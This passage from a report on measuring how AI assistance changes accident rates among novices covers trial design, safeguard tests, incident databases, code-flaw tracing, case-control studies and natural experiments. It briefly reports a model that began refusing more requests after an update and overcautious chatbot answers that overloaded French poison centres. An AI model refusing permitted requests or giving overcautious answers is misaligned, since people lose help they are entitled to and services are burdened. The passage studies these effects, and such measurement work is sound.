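Participants might behave more naturally if researchers deceived them into believing that the children were real, but some would be distressed to learn that they had exposed the children's records. Researchers could avoid this deception by telling participants that the records are invented, that testers will attack the app, and that participants will lose money if the attack succeeds.

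Some of the risk comes after the trial. A person who has successfully wired a practice board for a week may go home and open the real fuse box. Researchers should tell all participants, including those who did well, exactly which dangers they missed. A follow-up a few months later could show whether taking part changed what people attempt.

### Learning and changing models

As people get used to AI, they may learn to ask better questions, or they may stop checking its work. A one-week trial can't show these changes, but repeating the exercise with a different app after one, four and eight weeks would help distinguish them. The hazards would need to change each time, since people who find an open database once learn to look for it again. A final session without AI could test what participants had learned.

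Long trials lose participants, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 people stopped early or missed too many sessions. AI's benefit for growing cells was statistically significant among those who stayed but narrowly missed significance among all participants. In an accident trial, people might leave because they had a scare or because they found the job boring, so researchers should ask them why they left.

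The AI may also change during the trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. Active Site deliberately gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in the seventh week. That is realistic, but it means the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

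If possible, researchers should get the developer to keep one version of the model available throughout the trial. If they can't, they should run all groups at the same time, so that an update affects every AI group equally, and record the version used in each session. Even if the model doesn't change, the results may be out of date by the time the trial ends. Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between.

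A quicker test would be to save participants' requests and give them to each new model. This would show whether the model still makes the same errors, but not whether a person would notice them or attempt something harder. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores, using results from earlier trials, but nobody has such trials for accidents yet.

### Testing a warning, a pause or a competence check

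Once the trial is running, researchers can test each additional safeguard by adding just one group, which uses the same AI with that safeguard, and comparing it with the ordinary AI group. One group might see a warning that the app stores children's data. Another might face a forced ten-minute pause before publishing and be asked to try opening a record while logged out. A third might have to pass a competence check before publishing by showing who can see each record.

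Deng and colleagues found that added security instructions more than halved how often an agent repeated a flaw, but they tested the agent without human users. A person might override the instructions, or trust the agent with a more sensitive project because of them. Participants should therefore learn about a safeguard before deciding whether to attempt the task, as they would from an advertisement.

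A safeguard that blocked every app would prevent every leak, so researchers also have to count the safe apps that people no longer publish. With invented results for 350 people per group:

| | Exposed apps | Safe apps | Safe apps lost per exposure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 42 | 168 | – |
| Warning | 38 | 162 | 1.5 |
| Forced pause | 30 | 160 | 0.7 |
| Competence check | 15 | 135 | 1.2 |

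The competence check prevents the most exposures, but the pause loses fewer safe apps for each exposure it prevents. Which is better depends on how harmful a leak is compared with the value of a working app. Some people who fail the check may switch to a tool without one, so researchers should let participants switch and count the apps they publish there.

With groups of this size, only the competence check's effect would be large enough to detect reliably. Confirming the warning's effect would take about 12,000 people per group. A trial of 350 would probably find "no significant difference", which a company could wrongly present as proof that warnings don't work. In such cases, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

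Researchers can also test several safeguards on the same people. They would randomly assign the warning, the pause and the check independently of one another, creating eight combinations. Half of the participants would get each safeguard, so 700 people could provide three comparisons of 350 against 350. This works well only if the safeguards don't interfere with one another. For example, people who have just sat through a pause might click past the warning more quickly, and measuring that interaction would require a much larger trial.

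## Counting accidents in the real world

Researchers need data on real accidents to learn how many people get hurt rewiring their homes with a chatbot's help. Even a very good trial of a school-trip app can't show that. Public databases already list thousands of AI incidents. They can show that a kind of accident happens, but not how often it happens or whether AI made it more common.

### How the databases collect cases

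Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. Its definition of an incident covers "an alleged harm or near harm event". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. Most of these people submit articles they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what they read.

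The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some of these are duplicates, because the system adds articles to an event for only four days, and a later article about the same accident may become a new incident.

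The monitor counts RedAccess's whole scan of AI-built apps as one incident, in the OECD entry *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security*. The entry's AI-written summary gives the number of apps that exposed sensitive data as over 5,000, the higher of the two press figures. A single leaking app that made the news would add just as much to the monitor's total.

### No denominator

Airlines can show that flying has become safer because they know how far people fly. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI incident databases have no equivalent of the passenger mile. The OECD entry on leaking apps, for example, leaves out the 380,000 public items that RedAccess found.

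Mengesha and colleagues use a mental health case to show how much this can matter. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They also searched the databases for matching incidents.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
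| Separate individual cases in those entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share of those conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Although the number of entries rose almost tenfold, these estimates suggest that the chance of a harmful response fell by nearly half. The number of harmful conversations still rose by two-thirds because people used chatbots more. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put the probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen at only 59%.

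Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried something similar for AI as a whole. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents nearly quadrupled and their index of use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The drop is encouraging, but the incident index combines news reports with lawsuits, banned accounts and other company disclosures, and the researchers consider it weak. It also covers deliberate misuse and all kinds of users, so it can't show whether novices have become safer.

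### Uneven reporting

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps that must happen before an accident enters a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each step, fewer than 2% would enter the database. AI's part in a wiring accident would often go unrecognised, because a hospital treats the burn without asking whether the patient used a chatbot.

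The filters let through some harms far more easily than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that acute and legally visible events are more likely to appear than harms that build up slowly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that reliance on the media favours incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. An amateur's kitchen fire is acute but also private and fairly ordinary, so it would probably go unreported.

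A steady bias would matter less for trends. If databases always captured 1% of accidents, a doubling of entries would still mean a doubling of accidents. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they compare two periods. However, reporting on AI has not been steady. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, attributes part of the rise to increased media scrutiny. Trout and colleagues suspect that reporting is getting less complete as AI accidents become too routine to be news.

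### No record of the user or the alternative

The OECD entry describes the leaking apps as "often created by non-experts", but gives no number. Without knowing how experienced the builders were, researchers can't tell whether novices had more leaks than programmers did. They also can't tell what the builders would have done without AI.

The databases also leave out the accidents that AI prevents. Every entry involves AI, so the databases contain no accidents without AI for comparison. A database could keep growing even while accident uplift was negative.

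Researchers can still use entries in the AI Incident Database to choose which hazards to plant in experiments and to set a minimum for the number of accidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) proposes grouping "variants", meaning incidents in which the same system causes similar harm in the same way. A cluster of variants could alert a company to a repeated error even if nobody knew how common it was.

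### Tracing software flaws to AI tools

For software, researchers can sometimes start from the flaw and work back to the tool that wrote it. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does this for flaws in public security advisories. Programmers store code as a series of saved changes, called commits, which usually include the author's name and a short message. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the main steps:

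1. Find the commit that fixed the flaw.
2. Trace the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them.
3. Check that commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a credit as co-author.
4. Have a language model judge whether the commit really caused the flaw.

Between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, the project linked 78 flaws to AI tools and rated 43 of them critical or high in severity. It had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% came with a fix to trace. The 78 flaws are 0.17% of all the advisories scanned, or about 0.7% of those with a fix.

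Neither percentage measures the share of flaws that AI causes. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said the count was a lower bound because the team simply couldn't detect AI in the other cases. When the count stood at 74, Zhao estimated the true number at five to ten times that, or roughly 400 to 700, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. One reason for the gap is OpenClaw, a project with over 300 advisories that relies heavily on vibe coding. Its developers have removed most of the AI signatures, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases there.

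The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Growing use of AI could explain much of the rise, since Zhao put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at over 4% and climbing. The counts for different tools are also hard to compare. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most cases, partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

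Dividing the number of flaws by the number of AI-written commits gives a meaningful rate only if researchers detect AI in the same way for both counts. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several detection methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for its bot account found 28,154. If researchers counted flaws with the combined methods but commits only by bot account, the rate would be about 30 times too high.

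AI tools also repair flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for traces of AI agents in the commits that security advisories cite, which are often the fixes. A net figure would have to subtract the flaws that AI removed from those it added. Even then, it would cover few novices, because the software they build, such as a booking app for a dentist, would rarely get a public advisory.

### Inspecting a random sample of finished work

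Inspectors could visit a random sample of homes with recent electrical work and look for dangerous faults, without knowing whether the person who did the work had used AI. An interviewer would separately ask who did the work, how experienced they were, whether they used AI and what they would have done without it. This would fill all three gaps in the databases and count safe jobs along with dangerous ones.

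Finding the right homes would be the expensive part. If amateur wiring leaves a dangerous fault in 20% of jobs done without AI and 30% of jobs done with it, inspectors would need to check about 290 jobs of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If 5% of homes had amateur wiring done in the past year and a fifth of those jobs involved AI, one home in 100 would qualify for the AI group, so researchers would have to contact about 29,000 households. They could do that by phone or post and inspect only the homes that qualify.

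An audit of this kind counts hazards rather than injuries, and it can't include houses that have already burned down. People who know their work was illegal may refuse to let inspectors in. AI users may also have taken on harder jobs, so inspectors would need to rate each job's difficulty.

### Adding a question to existing records

Poison centres, emergency departments and insurers already record accidents, but they mostly don't ask about AI. Adding a question about it would be much cheaper than building a new system. America's Poison Centers, for example, runs a national database of over 83 million records that receives new data about every five minutes.

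Researchers have used such records to study other changes. *Impact of legalization on cannabis exposure calls* examined cases from 2013 to 2021 at the poison centre in British Columbia, where staff fill in standard fields and write a note about each call. The researchers read all the notes and removed cases that staff had wrongly coded as cannabis exposures. Notes could also show what an AI had advised, which a yes-or-no answer can't.

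A question about AI use has to separate use before an accident from use after it. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции*, reports that frightening or overcautious AI answers have overloaded French poison centres with calls. Doctors there hesitate to discourage callers in case they miss a real poisoning. The share of callers who mention AI could therefore rise sharply even if AI advice had caused no poisonings.

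Even if researchers knew exactly how many injured people had used AI, they would also need to know how many amateurs use it overall. Suppose 30% of people with wiring injuries had used AI. That would be alarming if 10% of all amateurs use it, but reassuring if 50% do.

### A case-control study

A case-control study compares people who had an accident (the cases) with people who didn't (the controls). It suits rare accidents. If one wiring job in 1,000 causes an injury, researchers would have to follow 200,000 jobs to see 200 injuries. In a case-control study, they can find 200 injured people directly from hospital records.

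Suppose researchers interview 200 people injured while doing home wiring. They also interview two control groups, 400 people who did such work unhurt and 400 people from the general public. They ask the injured people whether they used AI for advice about home wiring in the month before the accident, and they ask the controls about the month before the interview.

| | Used AI | Did not | Odds of having used AI |
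|---|---|---|---|
| Injured doing home wiring (200) | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |
| Did home wiring unhurt (400) | 80 | 320 | 0.25 |
| General public (400) | 20 | 380 | 0.053 |

The result is an odds ratio, which is the odds among the injured divided by the odds among the controls:

$$\text{compared with unhurt amateurs: } \frac{60/140}{80/320} \approx 1.7 \qquad \text{compared with the public: } \frac{60/140}{20/380} \approx 8.1$$

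When accidents are rare, an odds ratio is close to a risk ratio, so the odds ratio of 1.7 (95% interval about 1.2 to 2.5) means that, among people who attempted the work, AI users were about 1.7 times as likely to get hurt as non-users. The odds ratio of 8.1 also includes any effect of AI on who attempts the work, because most of the public did no wiring. It is 4.75 times as large as the 1.7 because the unhurt amateurs had 4.75 times the public's odds of having used AI.

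If AI alone caused these differences, a ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 25 of the 60 injured AI users would have been unhurt if they had done the same jobs without it. A ratio of 8.1 would mean that about 53 would have been unhurt without AI, since many of them would never have started. An AI that talked people out of dangerous repairs would lower the ratio in the comparison with the public, but not necessarily in the comparison with other amateurs.

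### What else could explain the odds ratios

Confounding occurs when something else affects both AI use and accidents. In the comparison with unhurt amateurs, inexperience is the obvious suspect. Novices may ask an AI more often than experienced amateurs do, and they may also get hurt more often with or without it. The same invented totals could come from these two groups:

| | AI users among the injured | AI users among the unhurt | Odds ratio |
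|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Experienced amateurs | 10 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 60 of 200 | 80 of 400 | 1.7 |

Within each group, AI makes no difference. The ratio of 1.7 appears only because novices make up half of the injured and a quarter of the unhurt. Researchers who didn't record experience would attribute the ratio to AI.

Job difficulty is harder to adjust for. If people ask an AI because they already face a difficult job, researchers should compare jobs of similar difficulty. But if AI led people to choose a harder job, that adjustment would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Asking people what job they had planned before they consulted the AI would help, as would reporting the result with and without the adjustment.

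Much of the confounding in the comparison with the public comes from differences in who has a reason to do wiring. Tenants rarely rewire a kitchen, and they have little reason to ask an AI how. Researchers could restrict the comparison to homeowners of similar age and income, but AI still may not have caused the attempt, because someone who has already decided to replace a socket is likely to ask an AI about it. The 8.1 could therefore be far too high. It might be better to ask people whether they regularly used AI for any purpose before the repair came up.

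Memory is a problem in both comparisons. An injured person has gone over the day many times and may remember a chatbot's advice that an unhurt person has forgotten. Other injured people may hide their AI use because they are embarrassed or fear losing an insurance payment. Researchers could ask participants to check their chat history during the interview. To include fatal accidents, they would have to ask the victims' relatives.

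### Bans, outages and staggered releases

Sometimes a decision that has nothing to do with accidents changes who can use AI. Such a natural experiment avoids much of the confounding because people didn't choose whether to have access. Italy banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, over data privacy. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study software development, comparing programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after it.

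The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison country from the change in the affected one. Suppose weekly wiring injuries fall from 10 to 9 per million people in a country with a ban, and from 10 to 9.8 in its neighbour. The ban seems to have prevented 0.8 injuries per million people a week, which would mean AI had been adding about that many. If injuries rose during the ban instead, AI had probably been preventing them. This method doesn't require asking injured people about AI, and the estimate includes injuries to people who attempted repairs because of AI.

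Companies also create natural experiments when they release a tool in some countries first. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from the United States, Britain and Canada, which had received an AI writing tool, with petitions from Australia, which had not. It first checked that trends in those countries had been similar before the release. A comparison of accidents would need the same check, because a cold winter or a new building rule in one country could look like an effect of AI.

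The effect also has to be large to be detectable. In a country of 60 million people with 10 injuries per million a week, a four-week ban would cover about 2,400 injuries. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 2%, so an 8% change would stand out but a 1% change would not. An outage of a few hours covers far fewer accidents, and people may postpone a repair until the chatbot works again. During a longer ban, they may switch to another chatbot, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

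### Who could collect the data

AI companies have the best data on attempts. They can tell from their logs how many people ask about fuse boxes, how experienced those people say they are and whether the AI warned them. OpenAI has made this kind of estimate even for a subject as sensitive as suicide. It estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a figure cited by Mengesha and colleagues.

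Logs rarely record what happened after a conversation ended. A user who gets a shock may never return to the conversation, and one who says "it works" may have left a loose wire in the wall. AI companies also have an interest in favourable results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when incident data stay inside a company, outsiders can't analyse them or hold it to account. An independent team would need at least the definitions behind any published count, and preferably a way to check a sample.

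Insurers have records of customers who don't file claims as well as those who do, which gives them a denominator that the news databases lack. Trout and colleagues, who include people from several insurance companies, want insurers to build a shared incident database. They note that most insurance for AI risks is "silent", meaning that existing policies cover the losses without naming AI, so a home insurer may already be paying for AI-assisted accidents without knowing that AI was involved. Claims data would still miss uninsured people and small injuries, and customers may not admit to using AI if they think the insurer might refuse to pay.

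Regulators could require hospitals, poison centres and fire services to ask the same question about AI in the same words. Trout and colleagues also recommend that a US agency set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting system for AI incidents, like the one NASA runs for aviation. The reports would be useful for learning about near misses but not for estimating rates, because nobody would know how many people had chosen not to report.

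### Do companies have to report these accidents?

Mengesha and colleagues describe two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An ordinary chatbot user's death or severe injury might fall under the second duty, but the company would first have to learn of it and connect it to the model. Most burns, leaks and ruined projects would probably not be serious enough to require a report.

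Even the accidents that companies report may not produce useful statistics, because the law doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 are narrower: they apply to a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over AI. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI incidents to be reported as of May 2026.

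The companies' own commitments have a similar gap. Those that Vaccaro and colleagues describe cover biological threats and weapons of mass destruction, so a chatbot could contribute to thousands of separate household injuries without triggering any of these commitments.

European rules also require companies to monitor high-risk systems and systemic-risk models after release, but they don't specify how to analyse the data. These requirements may be the easiest place to add a measure of accident uplift. The AI Office could ask companies to report attempts, warnings and known accidents in a few risky activities, such as wiring and changing the dose of a medicine.

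### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and crimes. A dataset that linked those conversations to hospital records would be valuable to researchers, but also to blackmailers, employers and the police. Removing names may not make people anonymous, since a detailed account of a rare illness can identify someone. Monitoring conversations could also cause accidents if it made people afraid to ask whether they had taken too many pills.

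This is a strong objection to collecting everyone's conversations in one place, but most of the methods here don't require that. Companies can count conversations on their own systems and publish only totals, leaving out categories with very few people. In a case-control study, researchers can ask a few hundred participants for permission to read the relevant conversation. Natural experiments need only the number of accidents in each place and week.

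Each of these protections limits what researchers can learn. Totals don't show whether the people who received a warning were the ones who stayed safe. People who agree to share a conversation may differ from those who refuse, particularly if they had ignored the AI's advice. Researchers could start with totals and natural experiments, and ask for individual conversations only if they find signs of a problem that they can't explain with those data.
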